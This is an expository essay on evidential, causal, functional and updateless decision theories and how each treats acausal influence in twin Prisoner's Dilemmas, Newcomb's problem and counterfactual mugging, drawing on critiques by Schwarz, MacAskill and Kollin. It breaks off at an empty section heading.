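# Evidentialist and logi-causalist views of acausal influence

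## Three ways to count what depends on a choice

Acausal influence is the bearing that one agent's choice has on another's when neither physically affects the other. In the simplest example, two people who think alike face the same problem in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If one of them knows how alike they are, her own decision is evidence about what the other decides. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims, disagree about whether she should take that evidence into account when choosing. The term "acausal influence" is neutral in this dispute, since the influence may be only a correlation.

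The older debate was between causal decision theory (CDT), on which only an act's effects matter, and evidential decision theory (EDT), on which it also matters what the act is evidence of. Since about 2009, a group of writers around the online forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has defended a third position, that an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her reasoning procedure everywhere it runs. Evidentialists and defenders of this "logi-causalist" position both cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, but their views diverge when the other agent is only similar.

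### The game

The standard setting is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are symmetric, and the agent's are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating whether the other player cooperates or defects, so defection dominates cooperation. But if both players act on that argument, they get 1 point each, whereas they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

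All four numbers come from one sum:

payoff = 1 − (1 if the agent cooperates) + (3 if the other cooperates)

A player who cooperates gives up 1, and the other player receives 3. In the agent's own payoff, her act physically changes only the small middle term, the loss of 1. The large term, the gain of 3, depends on the other player's choice, and the dispute is about how she should think of that term while she is choosing.

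Now suppose the players are "psychological twins", who think alike and know it. Gibbard and Harper (1978) and David Lewis (1979) observed that each twin then faces a version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box with $1,000 in plain view. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. For each twin, the other's act corresponds to the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causal view that each twin should defect, because cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not bring it about.

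Douglas Hofstadter gave the opposite answer its best-known early form in 1983, under the name superrationality. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) lays out the argument. If reason alone determines the right move, every ideal reasoner in the same situation will find the same one. The game looks the same from both sides, so both players will make that move. This rules out the outcomes in which one player exploits the other and leaves a choice between 3 each and 1 each, so both cooperate. Their moves match because they apply the same logic to the same assumptions, not because of telepathy.

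Hofstadter's procedure works only for symmetric games, because in an asymmetric game there may be no such thing as "the same move". It also doesn't account for degrees of similarity, so a player who thinks the other is quite like her, but not an ideal reasoner, can't use it and needs probabilities to decide what to do.

### Conditioning and intervening

Evidential, causal and functional theorists all accept that an agent should maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she performs the act. They disagree about what "if" means here. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the ambiguity with a standard pair of sentences, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" and "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have." Anyone who knows that Kennedy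 died by gunfire accepts the first, which treats Oswald's innocence as new information about what happened. To judge the second, she has to imagine changing one event in 1963 and work out what would have followed, and she may well reject it.

Evidential decision theorists read the "if" in the first way and causal decision theorists in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, keep the second reading but change what the agent imagines altering. With U(o) for the value of an outcome o, and the sum running over all outcomes, the formulas are:

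- EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)
- CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)
- FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) · U(o)

FDT is functional decision theory. F is the output of the agent's decision function, the fixed mathematical rule that maps her beliefs and goals to a choice. The vertical bar denotes ordinary conditional probability. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a value, recomputes whatever is causally downstream, and leaves everything else unchanged.

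One graph shows how much this matters. Let both players run the same decision function:

```
        ┌──> A (agent's act) ──┐
F ──────┤                      ├──> V (agent's payoff)
        └──> B (other's act) ──┘
```

Suppose the agent has not yet worked out what F outputs and thinks "cooperate" and "defect" are equally likely. Each player does what F outputs nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite by mistake, and the two players' mistakes are independent.

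An evidentialist conditions on A. Her cooperating would be evidence that F came out "cooperate", so she reasons back along the arrow from F to A and then forward along the arrow from F to B. The chance that the other cooperates is 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) if she cooperates and 0.18 if she defects. Cooperating is worth 3 × 0.82 = 2.46 and defecting 1 + 3 × 0.18 = 1.54, so she cooperates.

A causal decision theorist intervenes on A, which cuts the arrow from F to A, so supposing a different act doesn't change the probability of F. The other agent cooperates with probability 0.5 whether she supposes that she cooperates or defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 1.5 and defecting 2.5, so she defects. Defecting would be worth exactly one point more at any other probability too.

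An FDT agent intervenes on F, and both players' acts depend on its output. If F outputs "cooperate", each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and the agent's expected payoff is 1 − 0.9 + 2.7 = 2.8. If F outputs "defect", each cooperates with probability 0.1, and her expected payoff is 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2. She therefore cooperates, as the evidentialist does, but her method is much closer to the causal theorist's.

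The agreement depends on what the node F represents. Suppose F represents a shared upbringing, and each player has her own decision function between that upbringing and her act. If the probabilities linking the two acts stay the same, the evidentialist's calculation does not change. But the FDT agent now intervenes only on her own function. The other player's act is no longer downstream of that function, so the FDT agent defects for the same reason as the causal theorist. Critics of FDT build on this point when they consider two agents who approximate the same theory differently.

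Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can infer what the other shows, even if neither calculator has affected the other. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because the second would still be pink if the buyer of the first had chosen green. An FDT agent preserves subjunctive dependence in the scenarios she imagines, but not mere correlations like the shared colour.

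Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty with this. Logic determines a fixed function's output, so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible, such as 6288 + 1048 not equaling 7336. Such a supposition is called a *logical counterfactual*, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to evaluate one. The FDT formula avoids the problem by taking the graph of dependencies as given. They write that how an agent could work out that graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in the subject.

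Evidentialists don't need such a graph, but they do need each option to have a nonzero probability. Conditioning on an act with probability zero is undefined, so an agent who is already certain what she will do can't compare that act with the alternatives.

### How much correlation is enough

The evidentialist's sums in the Prisoner's Dilemma reduce to a single number. Write P(C | C) for the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent does, and P(C | D) for the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects. Then:

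EU(cooperate) = 1 − 1 + 3 · P(C | C)

EU(defect) = 1 + 3 · P(C | D)

Let g, the *evidential gap*, be P(C | C) − P(C | D). Cooperating beats defecting by 3g − 1, so an evidentialist cooperates when g is greater than 1/3. With any cost c and benefit b in place of 1 and 3, the baseline cancels and the condition is

g > c / b

The example with slips had g = 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, comfortably over the line.

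Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. An agent might expect her partner to cooperate with probability 0.95 if she cooperates and 0.90 if she defects. Her partner is very likely to cooperate either way, but the difference is only 0.05, so she should defect. If the probabilities are instead 0.45 and 0.05, she should cooperate because the difference is 0.40, even though her partner will probably defect either way.

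The threshold also depends on the payoffs, so a verdict in the twin case is hard to interpret without them. In the version of the game that Fourny uses to present superrationality, mutual cooperation pays 2 and a lone defector gets 3, which makes the cost 1, the benefit 2 and the threshold 1/2. Yudkowsky and Soares give their twins $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection and $1,001,000 for a lone defector. This lowers the threshold to 1/1000, so an evidentialist will cooperate even if the resemblance is faint.

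Biologists know the same inequality as Hamilton's rule, the condition under which a gene for altruism spreads. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derived it from Richard Jeffrey's expected-utility formula, the classic statement of EDT. In his derivation, the conditional probabilities are the chances that a cooperator and a defector will each be paired with a cooperator. Cooperation has the greater fitness when the difference between these chances, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the cost. The derivation borrows only the mathematical form of Jeffrey's theory, so a causal decision theorist can accept all of the biology. Natural selection can favour a type that meets its own kind more often than chance, whatever the reason for the pairing, but it does not follow that a person deciding whether to cooperate should treat her choice as a way of picking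 her partner.

The rule also depends on the payoffs being additive. *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) defines biological relatedness as this same difference in probabilities. It also studies a game in which two cooperators get an extra amount d that neither could produce alone. For an evidentialist in this game, the condition becomes b·g + d·P(C | C) > c, so she must know how likely the other player is to cooperate if she does, as well as the gap.

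Since g is calculated from the agent's probabilities, it changes with what she knows. Suppose the agent in the earlier graph learns, before acting, that F came out "cooperate". The other player now cooperates with probability 0.9 whether or not she slips. Her act gives her no further evidence about the other player's choice, so g is zero and, as an evidentialist, she defects. The known fact *screens off* the correlation. However similar two agents are, an evidentialist has no reason to cooperate if she already knows enough about how both of them reason.

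### Choosing before looking

This makes knowledge look like a disadvantage, and some theorists respond by having the agent choose as if she did not yet have it. Counterfactual mugging, the problem that made this idea prominent, was introduced by Vladimir Nesov in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for a modest sum. On heads, he pays her a much larger sum, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

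Paying now is a pure loss, so an agent who reasons from what she currently knows refuses. Before the toss she would have agreed to pay, since half the time the arrangement makes her rich. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of both CDT and EDT refuse when asked to pay, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

An *updateless* agent pays. She picks the policy that looks best from the earlier state of knowledge and then carries it out. Wei Dai first described updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though not yet under that name. He asked the reader to take the place of a program that has access to its own source code and to an input recording everything it has seen, and that must choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out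 the later version of the rule. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the program computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the ways things might go and M(f, E) is the weight E gets on the supposition that the program implements f. It finds the best mapping, f\*, and only then consults its actual input X and returns f\*(X). The observation selects a line in a plan that is already complete.

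Updatelessness can also restore correlations that knowledge has screened off. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, made this point in a conversation transcribed in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger 2021). Asked how an agent should judge whether others resemble her enough to matter, Demski gave an evidentialist's answer, that she should consider how strongly their decisions correlate with hers. He added that the correlation usually rises a lot if she sets aside some of what she knows. He considered it unsolved which earlier state of knowledge she should go back to, since it is not clear that a realistic agent ever had a well-defined one.

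### Garrabrant's grid

The theories discussed so far differ in more than one respect, which their names don't show. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, proposed in the same conversation that a theorist faces three separate choices. The first is whether to evaluate options by conditionals or by counterfactuals. The second is whether to do so from the agent's present knowledge (updateful) or from an earlier vantage point (updateless). The third is whether to treat the agent as a particular physical thing or as an algorithm, which may be running in several places. These choices give eight combinations, five of which matter here.

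| Theory | Options judged by | Standpoint | The agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | counterfactuals | updateful | physical |
| EDT | conditionals | updateful | physical |
| TDT | counterfactuals | updateful | an algorithm |
| UCDT | counterfactuals | updateless | an algorithm |
| UEDT | conditionals | updateless | an algorithm |

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's 2010 forerunner of FDT. He and others gave it up because its followers refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. UDT has two forms, UCDT and UEDT, whose names come from the September 2022 essay *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*. In McAllister's formula they differ only in how they fill in M. A follower of UCDT asks what would happen if, contrary to logical fact, her algorithm implemented f. A follower of UEDT asks how probable each outcome is given that her algorithm implements f, and treats its output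 as still uncertain.

Demski thought the grid was slightly too coarse and would split its last column into three, because people can understand that they are choosing for every instance of themselves without seeing that they are choosing a whole policy. The distinction matters in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are open to view and the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the $1,000,000. The predictor responds to the agent's policy, meaning the rule for acting on what the agent observes.

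FDT's classification is not fully settled. The 2017 formula uses a "do" operator, which puts it with UCDT, and most critics read it that way. Rob Bensinger, who posted the transcript, said FDT was meant to commit to the algorithmic view and to updatelessness while staying neutral between conditionals and counterfactuals, and that the counterfactual presentation was easier to explain to philosophers. The paper partly supports his account, since a footnote mentions an evidential version of FDT, but sets it aside because no one had defined probabilities conditional on a false logical statement. UEDT has the same problem, so neither form of UDT is mathematically complete.

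Wei Dai was closer to the evidentialist side. Soares recalled, in remarks quoted in the MIRI/OP exchange, that Dai did not endorse FDT's causal-graph style of reasoning and was holding out for something like evidential conditioning under uncertainty about logic. Soares thought this was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. His account is second-hand and from memory, but the 2022 essay reaches the same view of Dai's early thinking from one of his forum comments. So "UDT" should not be taken as a synonym for the logi-causalist position.

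The people in that conversation all accepted the algorithmic view, but they treated the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals as open. Garrabrant leaned towards UEDT as the right theory for an ideal reasoner, but he thought that real agents are far from ideal and that counterfactual methods may handle their defects better.

### A rare word and a disputed requirement

The word "logi-causalist" comes from the same 2022 essay, which contrasts "logi-causalist counterfactuals" with logical conditional probability. The word is rare, and most writers speak of logical counterfactuals, subjunctive dependence, or FDT. But it is useful because it names the feature in dispute without bringing in updatelessness.

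The essay argues that an algorithm corresponds to a very precise logical statement, so any slight difference between two agents' algorithms leaves neither with logical influence over the other. Yudkowsky and Soares do not draw this conclusion themselves. They allow that the two calculators may differ in design, and they write that when a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper defending FDT, the agent cooperates with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. The essay quotes this line and objects that the paper does not explain why a close approximation should be enough.

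The objection seems fair as far as the published formalism goes. In the formula, an agent intervenes on one node, and another player's act either lies downstream of that node or does not. A graph can include noise between the function and the act, as the slips above did, which covers an imperfect copy of the *same* function, but it cannot represent a function that is merely similar. Arbital, which argues for logical decision theory, concedes that the timeless version may be unable to model anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places. In July 2026 a commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* wrote that even with a full theory of logical counterfactuals, the 2017 proposal would give only "Self-FDT", whose followers cooperate reliably with exact copies of themselves and with hardly anyone else.

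A reader of the 2022 essay replied that this takes the nodes too seriously. An agent includes a logical node in her model of the world because it helps her predict what follows from her decisions, and she may draw it as coarsely as her purposes require. That would loosen the requirement, but she would then need a principle for how coarse is too coarse, and the FDT literature doesn't yet contain one.

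## Exact copies, and what counts as the same algorithm

With an exact copy, it shouldn't matter how coarsely an agent draws her logical nodes, because the two players match at every level of detail. Suppose two deterministic programs run the same code on identical inputs. Each must cooperate or defect, and each seeks money only for itself. The payoffs are the ones Yudkowsky and Soares give their twins: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose twin gets nothing.

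### Two routes to $1,000,000

An FDT agent reasons about the argument she is working through. Her twin is working through the same argument, so both will act on its conclusion. She gets $1,000,000 if the conclusion is "cooperate" and $1,000 if it is "defect", so she concludes "cooperate". In the formula, she intervenes on F, which determines both acts.

An evidentialist does not need to consider F. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would be certain that her twin had too, and likewise for defecting. So P(C | C) is 1, P(C | D) is 0, and the evidential gap g is 1, its maximum. She too values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000.

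A causal decision theorist holds the probability that the twin cooperates fixed when she compares her acts, so she always values defecting at $1,000 more. If she is 99% sure that the twin will defect, she values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But if someone told her that she was going to cooperate, she would expect to receive $1,000,000, not $10,000. She can reply that her figures measure what her act would bring about, not what she will receive.

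The evidentialist and the FDT agent choose the same act and do the same calculations, but they rely on different facts. The FDT agent needs both players to compute the same function. The evidentialist needs only a correlation between their choices and some uncertainty about her own. Suppose the agent has already run the code and knows that it outputs "cooperate". An FDT agent can still assess defection by supposing, contrary to fact, that the function outputs "defect", in which case her twin defects too. Her confidence in the twin's cooperation therefore gives her no reason to defect. Defection now has probability zero for an evidentialist, so she can no longer assess it.

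Yudkowsky and Soares count this against the evidentialist, whose verdict in such cases depends on what she already believes about herself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees. He refereed their paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that many theorists think conditional probabilities can be defined even when the condition has probability zero. He also sees no reason to rank an act with an undefined value below every other act.

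### The case for defecting

Schwarz defends the causal verdict that a twin in a prisoner's dilemma should confess. In his version, two prisoners serve five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing dominates, and mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither prisoner would gain by changing their own choice alone. He grants that the twins choose alike by hypothesis, and that twins who stay silent fare better. But he argues that which kinds of people do well in this situation is a separate question from what a twin should do in it.

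Schwarz adds that we can get agents who do well against their twins by changing what they care about, without changing their decision theory. A prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own does at least as well by staying silent, whatever the clone does. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) instead thinks that defecting can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. A cooperator can benefit because other people can often detect her character and will treat her accordingly. If two copies meet only once, a causal theorist can get that benefit only before the copying, when she would gladly turn herself into a cooperator because the copy would inherit the change.

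Yudkowsky and Soares answer the dominance argument with their calculator analogy. They say that imagining the agent cooperating while her twin still defects is like imagining a working calculator that displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. Every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, and by theirs the FDT agent never chooses a dominated act.

Schwarz objects that causal theorists don't hold the agent's decision function fixed while they vary her act. When they imagine her choosing otherwise, they imagine her function giving the other output. This is a good answer in Newcomb's problem, where a fallible predictor could have been wrong, but it is weaker when the other player is a deterministic copy. If the agent's function outputs "cooperate", a twin who runs the same function on the same input can defect only if a machine malfunctions or the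 two started out different, and the problem rules out both. A causal theorist may answer that supposing someone acts otherwise in a deterministic world always means breaking something. But she still has to say why the break should occur in the agent's machine and not in the twin's. Her reason is that nothing the agent does affects the other machine, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether the agent controls her copy

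Some philosophers conclude that the agent has real power over her copy. In Joe Carlsmith's version of the case, the two are AI systems in identical simulated rooms, far apart, each with a whiteboard. If the agent wants certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, she only has to write them on her own. Carlsmith says that for all practical purposes she controls what the copy does. He accepts ordinary physics, in which no signal passes between the rooms, but he thinks she should treat the copy's act as up to her when she decides what to do.

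One reason to use the word "control" is that the two boards match no matter why she writes what she does. If she writes nonsense on a whim, or chooses a word by counting the letters in her last sentence, the copy's board will still show the same thing. Two people who merely tend to vote alike would soon vote differently if they chose their votes in such arbitrary ways.

But control usually runs in one direction, and here the copy has exactly as much influence over the agent as she has over it. She also can't use her influence to tell the copy anything, because if she learns something the copy doesn't know, their inputs differ and the guarantee no longer holds. Nor can she make the two boards differ, however large the prize.

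In *Notes on “Can you control the past”*, a reply to Carlsmith, Soares (2022) argues that controlling a copy seems magical because of a faulty framing of who "you" are. If the agent is an algorithm that runs in both rooms, she writes on both boards by ordinary means, and nothing acts at a distance. If she is the machine in one room, the copy is somebody else, and she has conclusive evidence about what it will write. So "control" is literally true only on the algorithmic view of the agent from Garrabrant's grid.

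A reader of Schwarz's post pointed to a more modest word, "ensures", which John Leslie used in a 1991 paper in *Mind*. Leslie described someone who throws a stone at a bird and so *ensures* that her perfect clone kills a bird too, and he called the relation "quasi-causation". "Ensures" suits deterministic copies because it allows the relation to run both ways and doesn't suggest a signal, but it doesn't fit when the match is only probable. An evidentialist needs neither word, because her rule refers only to what she would expect given each act. FDT's defenders need a relation stronger than evidence, though not necessarily control. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares say that the correlation with a twin is "not spurious" and that the agent's counterfactual reasoning should therefore preserve it.

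### What has to be the same

The guarantee holds because the problem stipulates identical code and inputs. Real agents differ at least a little, so an FDT agent needs to know which differences preserve her reason to cooperate.

The strictest standard requires the two agents to be in the same physical state. Sylvester Kollin discusses it in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*. On one conception of identity, anything that shares all of an agent's physical properties, apart from location, is that agent, so even a causal theorist might cooperate with a perfect copy. Kollin doesn't count this in favour of CDT, because a slight difference in the colour of the two rooms would break the identity and end the cooperation. Twins in different-coloured hats would also fail this standard, even if neither ever thought about hats.

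Comparing programs ignores irrelevant differences in hardware, and a program can make the comparison itself. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes a tournament of programs that can read each other's code, where an entry can at least cooperate with an exact copy of itself. But renaming one variable in the copy makes the check fail, even though the program behaves exactly as before.

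Identical code isn't sufficient either, since the inputs also matter. Suppose a light in the agent's room is on, which means her copy has already chosen. The copy had no such light when it chose. If both run a program that defects when such a light is on and cooperates otherwise, the agent will defect even though her copy cooperated.

Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a mathematical function, which suggests a standard based on inputs and outputs. Two programs compute the same function if they return the same output for every input, however they arrive at it. By this standard, renaming a variable makes no difference, and neither does the internal design of a calculator. The problem is that the outputs must match for every input. Kollin represents a decision theory as a table, possibly infinite, that pairs each situation with an act. If two agents' tables differ only in one row, about a choice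 neither agent will ever face, the agents still run different functions.

The 2017 formalism is at least as fine-grained. An FDT agent intervenes on a node labelled with her probabilities, her graph of dependencies and her observations, so when her observations change, she intervenes on a different node. In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent doesn't know which of two utility functions she has, and the two differ only in the value they give to a single pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a separate node for each. When the agent supposes that one node has a different output, the probabilities for the other don't change. If we treat twins the same way, a twin who values one thing differently no longer counts as a twin, unless somebody adds a node upstream of both twins' nodes.

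Comparing single rows of the table instead, so that the two agents need only have the same output on the present problem, would be too weak a standard. In an example from Arbital, an agent faces a stone with the word "cooperate" written on it. If she cooperates, their outputs match, but she loses $1,000 she could have had by defecting, since the stone would have read "cooperate" either way. She needs the other's output to match hers whichever output she gives. That condition seems right, but it is a logical counterfactual, and the standard of sameness was meant to determine which logical counterfactuals are true.

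Schwarz doubts that an FDT agent can use impossible suppositions to work out what her twin would have done. When mathematicians suppose something impossible in a proof, they accept anything that follows from it, including a contradiction. If an FDT agent's suppositions work the same way, "if F had output 'defect', my twin would have cooperated" is as acceptable as the claim she needs, that her twin would have defected. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians also reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, so the task can't be hopeless.

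In his reply to MacAskill, Abram Demski pointed to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. He thought it answers the charge that such probabilities are incoherent, but he conceded that so far it has yielded only a conditional "closer in spirit to EDT". The best formal tool available to a defender of FDT therefore favours the evidential version of the theory.

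Schwarz also asks why the agent has to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem, which might have been true or false. With a twin, however, she must also decide whether the twin would have been that kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different function, for a related reason. She would also have to imagine everyone who predicts her responding to the new function, and would need an account of which parts of the world change along with her.

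An evidentialist needs none of these standards. A hat or a light matters to her only if it brings g below 1/1000, the threshold for these payoffs.

### Two calculators and a father

All of these comparisons assume that we can tell what a machine's output is, but MacAskill argues that we must choose an interpretation to do so. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If people there use the sign as we do, their calculator works out each sum and then returns the negative of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign marks a positive number in their notation, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours and writes the answer differently. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm it "really" runs.

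Suppose a predictor simulates the agent. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm can depend on how its symbols are interpreted. She should take one box in Newcomb's problem if it does and both if it doesn't. Permissive accounts of computation add a further problem, because they allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to have the right structure to count as running an FDT agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine that the economy changed along with her choice.

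Demski accepts that this is a serious challenge and that a successful account must not have the consequence about the economy. But he thinks he needs facts about computation anyway, because whether an organism suffers depends on which computation is running. He concludes that anyone with a computational theory of mind faces the same difficulty. He also suggests that logical counterfactuals might be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are, though he admits that the extra indeterminacy is a drawback.

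The calculator example seems to be a stronger objection to the idea of sameness than to the idea of dependence. Whatever notation the foreigners use, anyone who sees 7336 on our calculator can infer that theirs shows −7336, because both displays depend on the sum 6288 + 1048. An FDT agent could leave open whether the two calculators run the same algorithm and ask only whether both displays depend on one piece of arithmetic. But Yudkowsky and Soares introduced subjunctive dependence as a relation between systems that compute the *same* function, so a defender who gives this reply has to say when two different functions are closely enough connected. The reply also doesn't help with the economy example, where the likeness is accidental.

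Schwarz worries that FDT counts too many agents as the same. On his reading, an FDT agent evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommended it, in which case all followers of FDT who faced the same problem would have done it too. They include a twin in a red hat, but also the agent's father in Schwarz's example. There, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that the man wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a causal theorist would.

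A commenter replied that the story is inconsistent, since the father must have had a father who reasoned the same way, and so on without end. Schwarz answered that he had never assumed perfect agreement between the generations and could see no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in such cases.

A defender could instead appeal to the labels on the node. If the father had different beliefs, he was computing the function on a different input, so the son may treat the father's output as fixed. But by the same reasoning, a twin who has noticed that her hat is red has a different input and is excluded too. An account of sameness broad enough to include the twin also includes the father. To include only the twin, a defender needs a principle that disregards her hat but not the father's different beliefs.

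### When a sign becomes a predictor

MacAskill's other objection concerns the point at which dependence begins. Suppose a physical condition, S, inclines people to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also causes $1,000,000 to be in the closed box. If S does this by itself, the correlation is merely statistical, and an FDT agent takes both boxes. If instead a person looks at S, predicts from it that the agent will take one box, and therefore puts the money in, the FDT agent presumably takes one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that a person's involvement should matter so much, and he points out that she could understand almost nothing of what she is doing. He also imagines making S gradually more complicated until it resembles a predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change would reverse the FDT agent's choice.

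Demski replies that all expected utility theories have sharp switches. An agent who prefers an option worth 1 to one worth 0.999 will switch after a very small change in either value. A causal theorist will also switch when her uncertainty about the causal structure shifts a little, even though an evidentialist would see no difference between the two cases.

Demski's comparison explains why there is a switch, but not why the relative value of the options should change so much there. If the prediction is right 99% of the time for each choice and depends on the agent's algorithm, she values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, so one box is worth $979,000 more. If the prediction doesn't depend on her algorithm, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The value of taking one box relative to taking both therefore rises by $980,000 at the step where dependence begins, although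 the prediction is no more accurate than before. An ordinary expected-utility agent switches between options when they are worth almost the same to her, so she loses little if she switches slightly too early or too late.

An agent who is unsure about the dependence can avoid the jump. If she gives probability r to the hypothesis that the prediction depends on her algorithm, the advantage of taking one box is

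980,000r − 1,000

This rises smoothly with r, and she takes one box when r is above roughly one in a thousand. The answer seems good, but it assumes there is a fact about dependence for her to be unsure of. MacAskill used the calculators to argue that there is no such fact.

### A predictor who is only a good psychologist

If a predictor runs an exact simulation of an FDT agent, the agent takes one box for the same reason that she cooperates with a copy of herself. MacAskill observes that most ways of predicting people aren't like this. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The predictor might also know how the agent has chosen before, or have painted the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour so that it is hard to leave behind. None of these methods involves running anything like the agent's algorithm, and MacAskill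 infers that FDT recommends taking both boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. Yet much of FDT's appeal comes from the intuition that taking one box is right.

In the nationality example, an evidentialist who knows that she is Scottish, and that the predictor used only nationality, also takes both boxes. Her nationality screens off the correlation between her choice and the prediction, because she can already infer the prediction from it. Her reasoning differs from the FDT agent's when she knows the predictor's record but not its method. Suppose the predictor is right 60% of the time for each choice, and the agent has no information that makes her an exception. Taking one box is then worth $600,000 to an evidentialist, and taking both is worth $401,000. With these prizes, she takes one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. An FDT agent can't calculate her expected payoffs until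 she has a view about how the predictor works.

Demski agrees that FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes more often than its defenders would like, and he treats fixing this as a further requirement for a theory of logical counterfactuals. But he doubts that taking one box is right against every predictor. Some problems may be Newcomb problems for an evidentialist but not for FDT, just as the transparent version is a Newcomb problem for FDT but not for an evidentialist.

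He also thinks that even the Scots example may involve some logical dependence. Suppose that a tenth of Scots read a particular fairy tale as children, and that it is part of why they take two boxes. If the agent is one of those readers and imagines choosing differently, she might imagine that the whole tenth chose differently too. This could change what a predictor expects of Scots, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction. MacAskill replies to the general point that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor reached her prediction. That is true of the evidentialist's case, but Yudkowsky and Soares base theirs on the difference between a predictor and a mere correlate. They can therefore accept taking two boxes in some of these examples, but this makes their argument for taking one box much less general.

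A predictor who is a very good psychologist falls between the simulator and the reader of signs. Kollin thinks this case raises the same problem of exactness as the twins, so a follower of UCDT might take both boxes. But he adds that much depends on what the psychologist is modelling. He assumes that the agent only approximates the ideal theory, so the psychologist might estimate either what that theory recommends or what this agent will do.

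```
Predictor models the ideal theory:

ideal theory ──┬──> agent's algorithm ──> act
               └──> prediction

Predictor models the agent:

ideal theory ─────> agent's algorithm ──┬──> act

└──> prediction
```

In the first arrangement, the prediction and the agent's algorithm are two separate approximations of one ideal. They may almost always agree, but the prediction isn't downstream of the agent's algorithm, so the logi-causalist takes both boxes. In the second arrangement, the prediction is downstream, even if the model is rough, and Kollin sees a good argument for taking one box. An evidentialist who believes the predictor is 99% accurate takes one box in either arrangement.

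Kollin leaves Newcomb's problem there, but the second arrangement covers more than one kind of predictor. Suppose that the psychologist has studied the agent's past choices but never modelled how she would think about the boxes. The psychologist's evidence then consists of the algorithm's outputs on other inputs. Schwarz asked defenders of FDT whether an agent who supposes that her algorithm has a different output on one problem may hold its outputs on other problems fixed. The answer determines whether the prediction changes in the agent's supposition. If she may hold them fixed, her record and the prediction stay the same, and she should take both boxes. If she must imagine a general change in how she chooses, her record changes and the prediction may change with it. But then she may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another, which is the result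 Schwarz warned about.

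## Two agents who approximate the same theory differently

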